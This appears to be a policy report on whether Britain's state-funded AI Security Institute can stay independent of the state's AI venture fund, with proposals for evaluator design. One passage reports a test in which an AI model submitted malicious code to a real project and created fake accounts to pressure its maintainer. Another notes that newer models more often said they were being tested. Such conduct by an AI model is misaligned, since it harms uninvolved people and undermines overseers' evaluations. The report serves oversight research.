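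Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has a post in both departments. He welcomed the Fractile and Agon investments in government press releases, and he also speaks for the institute. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took AI's risks seriously.

Narayan is probably the lowest-ranking official responsible for both the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI Security Institute. He called Fractile "the very best of British ambition", and it would embarrass him if the company then failed a safety test. It would embarrass him much more if the institute missed a danger that later hurt people. He therefore has reasons to want both favourable and accurate findings, and there is no public record of how he has weighed them.

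### Where the institute's money comes from

The institute's budget is about $80 million (£59 million) a year. The Treasury's October package added £120 million, which would raise the budget by about two-thirds if spread over three years. None of this money comes from the fund, so the fund's managers can't punish the institute by withdrawing it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have joined Anthropic and Amazon as backers of the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme. Their money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for the institute's tests, but it still gives companies that build or sell AI models a part in a programme that their evaluator runs. The effect on independence may depend on whether the backers help choose the grants and whether they can leave after an adverse finding.

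The larger gift is to another body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury announced £100 million for the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but that value is up to twice the government's own spending on the lab. If the government relies on these credits, it has a reason to stay on good terms with two developers whose models the AI Security Institute tests. That reason looks stronger than any the venture fund has created.

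The developers also control the institute's access to their models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If so, a private company limited the institute's work more than the state's fund is known to have done.

On the first check, Britain has a formal ownership conflict, which would matter in practice if the institute tested a company like Ineffable. I am highly confident that one minister oversees both bodies, but only moderately confident that the financial conflict is small, because the fund keeps its stakes secret.

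### How the fund is governed

Suzanne Ashman became the fund's managing partner in May 2026, after a decade in venture capital. According to UK Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a written answer to an MP, she won a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and ministers had no say in the result. This is reassuring about her appointment but does not show whether ministers can press the fund to back a particular company. The government is not known to have published a rule against that.

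Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) sets out how the fund handles Ashman's financial interests. She must stay out of decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict, and she agreed the details with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The statement doesn't name any companies, so outsiders can't tell which decisions it covers.

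Some of the names came out by accident. On 4 December, Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, an article for the news site The Nerve, that Ashman could profit from three companies in the fund's portfolio. She has carried interest, a share of the profits, in 17 investment vehicles belonging to her former employers, the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude. Three of these vehicles are connected with two of the companies, CuspAI and Olix. She also invested her own money directly in the third company.

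The Nerve had asked the business department in October whether she had investments in AI companies. The department replied by email that answering would cost more than the legal limit for freedom of information requests, but mistakenly attached her conflict-of-interest statement, dated 10 November. The department later asked The Nerve to delete it.

The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, had reported earlier, in October, on interests at the fund without implying wrongdoing. Both reports concern the fund, not the institute. Ashman's interests are a documented conflict of interest, of a kind that a fund hiring experienced investors will often face, but they are not evidence that she influenced an investment. As managing partner, she has no known authority over the institute's tests.

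Recusal keeps Ashman out of a decision, but she would still gain if the fund's money helped CuspAI succeed, and her colleagues may know what she owns. It is also unclear whether she must stay out of decisions about her companies' competitors, which matters because Olix and Fractile both make AI chips and the fund has invested in both.

Investors other than Ashman have also held senior posts. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* describes Wise as a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital. The institute's first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a partner at another venture firm, Plural. He also agreed safeguards with the permanent secretary, and the government published a list of his outside posts and companies. It could do the same for Ashman so that anyone could compare her interests with the fund's investments.

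I am fairly confident that the fund does poorly on disclosure, because the information outsiders needed reached them through a mistake. I have low confidence about the other half of this check, which is whether ministers can direct investments. No publicly known barrier keeps the institute's unpublished results away from the fund. Because one minister oversees both, such a barrier is the most useful thing the government could add.

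### Who directs the institute's work

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described her in both roles in May, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. She was therefore helping to set the government's AI policy while also helping to run the institute's tests of the technology.

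Jade Leung's policy work included economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credited her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. There is no evidence that she steered the institute away from a subject to help the industry. When The Star asked about her worries, she said she was kept up at night by how slowly governments respond compared with the speed of the technology.

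Leung's double role also had an advantage. An evaluator's warnings are more useful if someone close to the prime minister understands them, and Leung could explain a result without going through several layers of officials. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell whether the institute picked a subject because it was dangerous or because of the government's wider plans for AI.

Leung left both full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office, and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The taskforce works on the government's overall AI strategy, including growth, so some of the overlap remains. The government is not known to have published a list of other institute staff who worked on the fund. Such a list would help because a tester who advised the fund on a company should not later evaluate that company's models.

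Ministers also publicly assign work to the institute. Burnham wants it to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. These requests are reasonable, but staff who write standards for a summit have less time to test models.

The institute's 2025 renaming, when it stopped working on bias, had already shown that a minister can remove a subject from its agenda. Since then, its most prominent work has dealt with dangers that could slow the industry down, including cyberattacks and loss of control. If the fund's interests were shaping the agenda, one would expect the institute to avoid these subjects.

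Ministers' control of the agenda is therefore well documented, and confidence in this finding is high. Confidence that the fund has not influenced the agenda is moderate, because the fund was less than eight months old in early December and a change in research priorities can take longer than that to appear in publications.

### What the institute has published

In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Kendall as saying that many other countries now wanted to learn from the institute. This adverse finding about an American model made the British government look good, so its publication is little evidence of what would happen if a finding hurt the government.

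The institute's October 2026 report on its own testing incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, is better evidence. It describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

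The report was embarrassing for the institute, which is supposed to protect the public from this kind of behaviour but had let it reach a stranger. The institute then replayed the scenario and published results that made the model look worse. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

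The report is good evidence that the institute will publish its own mistakes and a major developer's failures, although people outside the institute had seen the malicious code, so the incident might have come out anyway. It does not show what the institute would do with bad news about a company in the fund's portfolio, because Britain has no known shares in Anthropic.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

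The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government trying to promote its AI investments would be unlikely to choose those words.

But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that Burnham asked the institute to release the letter on the same day that he called for an international agreement on AI safety. The letter supported his case. It shows that the institute can give a prime minister an alarming assessment, and that this prime minister was willing to let the public read it. The letter would be stronger evidence of independence if he had disliked its contents and the institute had published it anyway.

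The passages he read out also name no company, so publishing them put none of the fund's investments at particular risk.

The institute has been less forthcoming with Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This may have been poor administration, but an evaluator inside the prime minister's department needs scrutiny from people who do not work for him.

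The AI Security Institute has no known legal right to publish over a minister's objection, and in its first two years it shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. Its record of candour is good. We have moderate to high confidence in its candour about foreign developers and its own mistakes, but low confidence that it could publish a finding the government wanted to keep quiet.

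### No known interference

Burnham's government sets the AI Security Institute's budget, gives it tasks and can ask it to release a letter. It also decides how much money the Sovereign AI Fund receives. But there is no known case of a minister, an official or anyone at the fund changing, delaying or blocking one of the institute's findings.

The absence of reported interference is some evidence that none has occurred. The institute has published several results that were awkward for powerful companies, and journalists have been looking closely at the fund. The American press reported the pause in CAISI's publications, and a similar order in Britain might well have leaked too.

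It is still weak evidence about the fund, because the institute has probably not yet found a serious danger in a model from a company that the fund partly owns, which is when the fund's interests would matter most. Ineffable Intelligence is the company most likely to produce such a model. If it releases a powerful model, readers can check whether the institute tests it as thoroughly as it tested Claude Mythos, and how soon the institute publishes the result.

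## How much a safety claim from a state-funded evaluator is worth

A reader who sees a clean report usually can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong or someone softened its findings. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that doubt should matter. The inputs below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The surveys of health researchers can't supply them, since they covered pressure but not how often a bad result was changed to a good one.

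### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 (10%) are dangerous. An evaluator's tests flag 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. The evaluator therefore publishes adverse findings about 80 dangerous systems and 45 safe ones, and clean reports about 20 dangerous systems and 855 safe ones. For a system with a clean report, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous, given a clean report) = (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875 = 2.3%

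A system with a clean report has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3%. After an adverse finding, the chance is 80 in 125, or 64%.

Now suppose an official changes 30% of the adverse findings to clean reports, regardless of which findings are correct. On average, this gives clean reports to another 24 dangerous systems and 13.5 safe ones. Clean reports now cover 912.5 systems, 44 of them dangerous, so the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous rises to 4.8%. The remaining adverse findings cover 87.5 systems, and 56 of those are dangerous, which is still 64%.

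The table adds some other ways in which the reports could mislead.

| What goes wrong | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% | 64% |
| An official turns 30% of adverse findings into clean reports | 4.8% | 64% |
| An official turns all adverse findings into clean reports | 10% | No adverse findings appear |
| The tests flag only 30% of dangerous systems | 7.6% | 40% |
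| Half of the dangerous systems are dangerous in a way that nobody tests for | 6.3% | 49% |
| An official turns 30% of clean results into adverse findings | 2.3% | 22% |

When an evaluator suppresses adverse findings, its clean reports become weaker evidence of safety, but any adverse findings it publishes are as credible as before. A clean report from an honest evaluator lowers the reader's estimate of the danger by about three-quarters, from 10% to 2.3%, and one from the compromised evaluator still lowers it by about half.

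Suspicion alone also makes a clean report less reassuring. A reader who thinks the official is as likely to suppress 30% of adverse findings as to suppress none should put the chance of danger after a clean report at 3.6%, even if the evaluator is honest.

An official may prefer to withhold a bad report rather than rewrite it. Clean reports then keep their full value, but a missing report becomes a warning sign. If the evaluator publishes everything else, a system that it tested but never reported on has a 64% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluator also leaves a fifth of its clean results unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, that chance drops to 13%, barely above the reader's initial estimate. An official can therefore hide bad news quite well at an evaluator that publishes irregularly.

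Agenda bias is harder to correct for than suppression. In the table's fifth row, nobody has interfered with any report, yet clean reports are less reliable than under 30% suppression. A reader who suspects suppression can trust clean reports less, but if nobody tests for a danger, there is no report on it to discount, and the reader may not know that one is missing.

The model is weak in treating danger as yes-or-no and in assuming that the official suppresses true and false alarms at the same rate. If the official suppressed 30% of the true alarms and none of the false ones, the chance of danger after an adverse finding would fall from 64% to 55%. Security officials might well suppress true alarms more often without meaning to, since the best-supported warnings tend to contain the most sensitive details.

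The model also assumes that the state always prefers a clean report, but a state may want bad news about a foreign competitor. In that case (the table's last row), clean reports keep their value, but an adverse finding now means a 22% chance of danger. American tests of Chinese AI models are the obvious place to look for this problem.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

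CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyberattack tasks than DeepSeek's best. When researchers planted malicious instructions in a simulated task, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the leading American models. When researchers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

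In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further than these results. He said that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is not evidence about other foreign developers, such as France's Mistral.

The announcement also overstated the finding on price. It said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

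Outsiders could not repeat the whole evaluation because some of the benchmarks were private, but they could check the public part because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to rounding or luck, so any bias would have to come from the choice of tests and comparison models. The conclusion that this DeepSeek model had much weaker safeguards therefore looks fairly reliable, but Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI does not.

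A low score on cyberattacks in CAISI's tests makes a Chinese model look less advanced but also less dangerous, so "adverse" is too simple a description. A government that wanted to discredit DeepSeek would want low scores for both ability and safeguards. That bias would exaggerate how easily people can misuse the model and understate how much harm they could do with it.

### Later reports on Chinese models

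Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported that the private testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI agreed a month later that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but called it "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model.

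CAISI published its scores, so readers can judge that phrase. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 14 percentage points higher than the DeepSeek model on one cyber benchmark and the same on the other. It beat every American model in the comparison on one mathematics test. CAISI also reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Someone trying only to discredit the model would not have emphasised that difference.

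CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in May, is the most careful of these reports. CAISI fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that helps a Chinese competitor.

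CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Based on its own figures, DeepSeek had put the model about level with those released two months earlier. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the other three, it was 33 to 39 points behind. Two of those three are not public, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the third from a sample of the tasks.

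This pattern would appear if DeepSeek's training data had included the public questions, or if a tester had built private tests that happened to suit its own country's models. CAISI's advance commitment makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, and outsiders who can't see the private questions can't determine which explanation is right.

American politicians are eager for reports of this kind. President Trump was under pressure in July 2026 to respond to Chinese models that many companies preferred to stronger but more expensive American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of these models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and warned that ordinary evaluations might miss some of their risks. A report that found no problems with a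 Chinese model would not reassure anyone who took that warning seriously.

InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, cited that July's joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as proof that American models were still ahead and that the president's light regulation was working. But the test, run by UK AISI and CAISI, measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Someone worried about cyberattacks could reasonably read that as a warning about the American models. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards work.

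No one has documented interference with any of these results. CAISI's measurements look more reliable than the political statements about them, so the scores are a better starting point than the press release.

### What an outside review can add

A second evaluator can do a lot to offset doubts about the first. In the invented example, a clean report from the compromised evaluator left a 4.8% chance that the system was dangerous. If an honest evaluator with the same error rates also cleared the system, that chance would fall to about 1.1%, provided the two did not tend to make the same mistakes.

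Reviewers more often read someone else's evidence than run their own tests. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed evidence for Anthropic several times. Both organisations are private, but a reviewer could examine a state institute's claims in the same way.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers and users did not want. The argument consisted of eight numbered claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because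 of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

The reason for a "low risk" rating matters more than agreement on the rating. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, the safety claim no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it. A reader who saw only the words "low risk" would not know the claim had this limit.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the worked example, that means doubting that the tests flag close to 80% of dangerous systems. If the figure were 30%, the chance that a system is dangerous after a clean report would be 7.6%, even if nobody interfered.

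METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could share this conclusion with readers, who could not examine the examples themselves.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. Still, the public would never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked. As with suppression in general, this makes METR's agreement that the risk was low slightly weaker evidence, without weakening its criticisms.

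METR got better terms for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether the missing material mattered. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

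*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what readers of the August report had missed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it made an uncertain result sound settled.

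A review can also lead a company to rewrite a claim. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its report. Readers could therefore see what the reviewers had thought before Anthropic responded.

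Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence, citing its own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. The rule on shares addresses a financial conflict of interest, but Gyges is mostly concerned about social ties and Anthropic's control over access.

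Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Outsiders would no longer have to trust an evaluator's judgment, only that it isn't lying about the evidence. This would help a state institute at least as much as METR, because readers could check the institute's reasoning even though they can't remove its ties to its government.

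### What a safety claim should disclose

A state-funded evaluator could answer the main doubts about its claims with half a page of disclosures. The table lists six and compares them with the Kimi K3 assessment, which was fairly open by the field's standards.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it | The Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the work | The payer may be able to punish an adverse finding | Not stated, though both institutes are government bodies |
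| What the state owns of the developer and its competitors | A stake gives a reason to doubt a clean report, and a stake in a competitor gives a reason to doubt an adverse finding | Not stated, though neither government is known to own part of Moonshot |
| Who chose the tests, and when | Someone who chooses after seeing results can pick the answer | The tests are named, with a note that the way Moonshot's model was hosted limited them, but not who chose them |
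| Who saw the draft, and what changed | Readers can look for softened conclusions | Not stated |
| What the evaluator left out | A missing result may be the important one | The limits of the tests are clear, but the American models have no names |
| Whether anyone can repeat the work | Others can catch mistakes and bias | Partly |

Officials will resist the fifth disclosure most, but METR has shown that it can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence at the top that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. An evaluator can write such a sentence without revealing any secret, and readers should know if it can't write one truthfully.

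The last disclosure needs more than a yes or no, because outsiders can sometimes check only part of a result. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the main cyber benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark is public and, according to TechInformed, Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so outsiders with enough computing power can check its score. They can't check the American average, because the institutes did not name the models and tested versions with the safeguards turned off, which the public can't use.

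## How to set up a fund-financed evaluator that can report bad news

A government that wants to pay for AI testing out of a state investment fund has to decide the evaluator's legal form and funding, who appoints its head, who picks its projects and what it may publish. It also has to decide how to keep the evaluator separate from the fund and what to do about the state's shares. These arrangements have to hold even when the evaluator finds something that will cost the fund money. The sums below assume an evaluator that costs £60 million a year, about as much as Britain's institute.

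### Legal form

A team inside a ministry is the quickest option, and its staff can usually see classified material. But the team is not a separate legal person, so it can't own an endowment or enforce a contract against its own minister. The minister can also withdraw any right it has to publish. A company that the fund owns could sign contracts, but the fund would appoint its directors and could close it.

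A non-profit can own its money and sue a funder who breaks an agreement, provided the founding documents don't let that funder replace the trustees. But it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. A public body with its own law can have that power, along with a guaranteed right to publish. Passing the law takes time, and parliament can later change it, as Norway's did with its fund's ethical rules. Still, it is harder for a minister to win a public vote in parliament to silence an evaluator than to order it directly.

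The PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors, is a non-profit, but federal law makes companies pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues borrow from it for their own scheme and add that a body outside government may avoid political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps. Salaries matter because the evaluator competes with developers for staff.

### Where the money comes from and how long it lasts

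An endowment gives the most security because nobody has to renew it. The capital needed is the yearly cost divided by the share of the capital that the evaluator spends each year. At a 4% payout:

£60 million ÷ 0.04 = £1.5 billion

If an endowment yields 4% a year, an evaluator that costs £60 million a year would need £1.5 billion. That is more than twice the size of Britain's Sovereign AI fund, and the same money would fund the evaluator through ordinary grants for 25 years. An endowment of £500 million would yield only £20 million a year, a third of the cost. The 4% is a guess about future returns, and at a cautious 3% the evaluator would need £2 billion. If its budget grew to £100 million a year, as the British institute's may, it would need £2.5 billion even at 4%.

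The government could instead let the evaluator spend the capital. If £500 million earned 4% a year after inflation, it would cover £60 million a year for just over ten years. Ten years of secure funding would cost a third as much as a permanent income, and may be nearly as useful in a field where leading developers release a new model about every two months. Even the £20 million a year from returns alone would pay enough people to finish and publish current work if ministers cut all the evaluator's other funding.

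An endowment also makes the evaluator's budget depend on the markets. If a £1.5 billion endowment lost 30% of its value, a 4% payout would drop from £60 million to £42 million. Basing the payout on the endowment's average value over three years would keep the first year's payout at £54 million. The evaluator should not hold shares in developers or their parent companies. If a tenth of its endowment were in such shares, a finding that lowered their price by 4% would cost it £6 million, about five weeks' spending.

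| Funding | What the government commits | Who could cut it after an adverse finding | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | £60 million a year | The minister, within a year | The evaluator keeps asking for money from people it may have embarrassed |
| Five-year settlement | £300 million | The minister, at renewal | Pressure builds in the last year |
| Endowment to spend | £500 million, once | Nobody for about ten years, short of a new law | The evaluator eventually has to ask for more |
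| Permanent endowment | £1.5 billion, once | The legislature, by changing the law | It is expensive, and a bad evaluator keeps its income |
| Levy on developers | Little or nothing | Whoever sets the rate | Developers lobby over the rate, and income falls when they spend less |

A government can reduce the last-year problem by extending the settlement by a year every year, so that the evaluator still has four years of funding if a minister refuses an extension.

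*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a voluntary levy, in which companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund that chooses and pays the testers. The paper puts this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company, so two of the largest spenders could cover the whole £60 million (about $81 million). Because the levy is voluntary, a company that dislikes its results could leave. A compulsory levy would prevent that. It would also end the evaluator's financial tie to the state fund, which makes it the main alternative to state fund money.

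If the money has to come from a fund, a single payment of about £500 million looks like the best value. The fund could pay it into the national budget, the route preferred in the commentary on the Santiago Principles, and the legislature could then pass it to the evaluator. After that, neither the fund's managers nor the minister would have a payment to withhold.

### Appointing and removing the head

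An independent board should appoint the evaluator's head, and neither the fund nor any one minister should choose most of its members. A single term of about six years would free the head from pleasing anyone to get reappointed. The board could end the term early only for incapacity, misconduct or serious failure, and would have to publish its reasons.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about online content, has a similar protection. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, separate trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. The trust still relies on Meta to add money, so the members' jobs are more secure than the board itself.

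If the head is protected from dismissal, a mediocre one may stay for years while the technology changes. A shorter term would limit the damage. The rules should also cover vacancies, because a minister can weaken an evaluator by never appointing a head. CAISSI, for example, has no permanent head. If the post stayed vacant for three months, a deputy could take over with the same protection.

### Choosing projects

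Ministers can reasonably name broad subjects in public, but the evaluator should choose the models and tests. When the state owns shares in an AI company, the most useful rule is that the evaluator automatically tests every model above a stated level of capability, whoever built it, so that nobody can quietly leave out that company's models. Frequent releases could fill the evaluator's whole timetable, so either the threshold has to be high or the standard tests have to be short.

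Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing starts and document every later change. They also propose a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, with neither the funders nor the original evaluator able to veto its use. A tenth of the budget, or £6 million a year, would pay for a fair amount of this work. They want payment to follow completed work, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more failures. A bonus for finding failures would also give the evaluator a conflict of interest.

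### Publishing

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends publication terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The developer would see the draft and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, say whether any redaction matters to the conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, already does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

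A state fund has no trade secrets in the model to protect, so it should not see the draft at all.

Security officials need to see some drafts. They could have 30 days to ask for specific cuts, and a judge or a legislative committee, rather than the minister who oversees the shares, could decide on any extension. If the evaluator and the officials still disagreed over details at the deadline, the evaluator could publish its conclusion on time without those details.

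Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator can also issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence. Without this option, a developer that withheld information might get a clean report because the testers found nothing.

Charnock and colleagues propose that when a danger is urgent or the developer ignores it, evaluators report it to the developer's board and, as the system matures, to a government body. If the state has a director on that board and the government body answers to the minister in charge of the state's shares, both reports go to an owner. The evaluator therefore also needs the right to report directly to a legislative committee.

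### Keeping the fund and the evaluator apart

Unpublished results will leak through the barrier if staff move freely between the fund and the evaluator. Nobody should work for both at once, and anyone who leaves the fund should wait before testing a company it invested in. Brundage and colleagues want similar cooling-off periods between auditors and the companies they audit. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent company employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. The same exception would work for people who come from a fund.

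Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel through which testers can report attempted interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. For a fund-financed evaluator, the channel would also have to cover interference by ministers and fund managers, and reports would have to go to someone outside both the ministry and the fund, such as the national auditor.

Under these arrangements, the fund would have to buy technical advice elsewhere, even though the evaluator's staff may be the best people in government to judge whether a start-up's technology works.

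### Selling the shares or standing aside

Selling the stake removes the financial conflict completely, but a strategic fund has reasons to keep its shares. An unlisted company may also have few buyers, and a forced seller gets a poor price. A government that believes in public ownership of AI will not sell.

Recusal works well for one official with a personal interest, but if a whole institute recused itself, the developer the state partly owns would escape its most capable tester. It would be better for the institute to run its tests as usual and for an evaluator with no tie to that state to repeat the important ones. A non-profit may be a safer choice for this than another country's institute. If two countries tested each other's part-owned developers, with Britain's institute checking Mistral and France's checking Ineffable Intelligence, each would have a reason to go easy on the other.

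Having outsiders repeat an evaluation is too expensive to justify when the state's stake is small. A government could require it once the state owned more than 1% of a developer, or once one developer made up more than 5% of a fund. These thresholds are arbitrary, but publishing them is better than letting the shareholder decide privately when a repeat is needed.

### What the existing standards cover

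The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside AI evaluations, in 2025. It covers access to the system, the evaluator's freedom to choose methods and measures of success, and disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, payment must not depend on results, and anyone who owns shares in the developer, or has a close relative who does, must stay out of the evaluation.

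*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes similar rules for auditors. Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose theirs. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other industries usually limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, though according to the paper this may be too strict for a field with so few clients. The paper also recommends that auditors be free of political influence, but its detailed safeguards are about money and jobs.

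Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. They write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are "harder to identify and contain", and they leave the solution to further research. A state that owns shares in a company has both financial and political conflicts. Even if the government sold its shares, a minister who had praised the company would still not want it to fail a test.

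ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect things such as lifts and boilers, comes closest to covering a state owner. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types:

- **Type A** is independent of everyone who designs, makes, owns or uses what it inspects.
- **Type B** inspects only for the organisation it belongs to.
- **Type C** also belongs to an organisation involved with the items, but inspects for outsiders too, with internal safeguards.

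A type A body may not share an owner or senior management with the maker of the items it inspects, unless those owners or managers cannot influence the result. A state institute that tests a developer the state partly owns would therefore have to show that its government can't influence its findings, which few national institutes could do today.

| Standard | Would it cover a state that owns part of the developer? |
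|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Only if the evaluator counts its government's shares as its own conflict and discloses them |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Not through its shareholding rules, which cover auditors and their firms |
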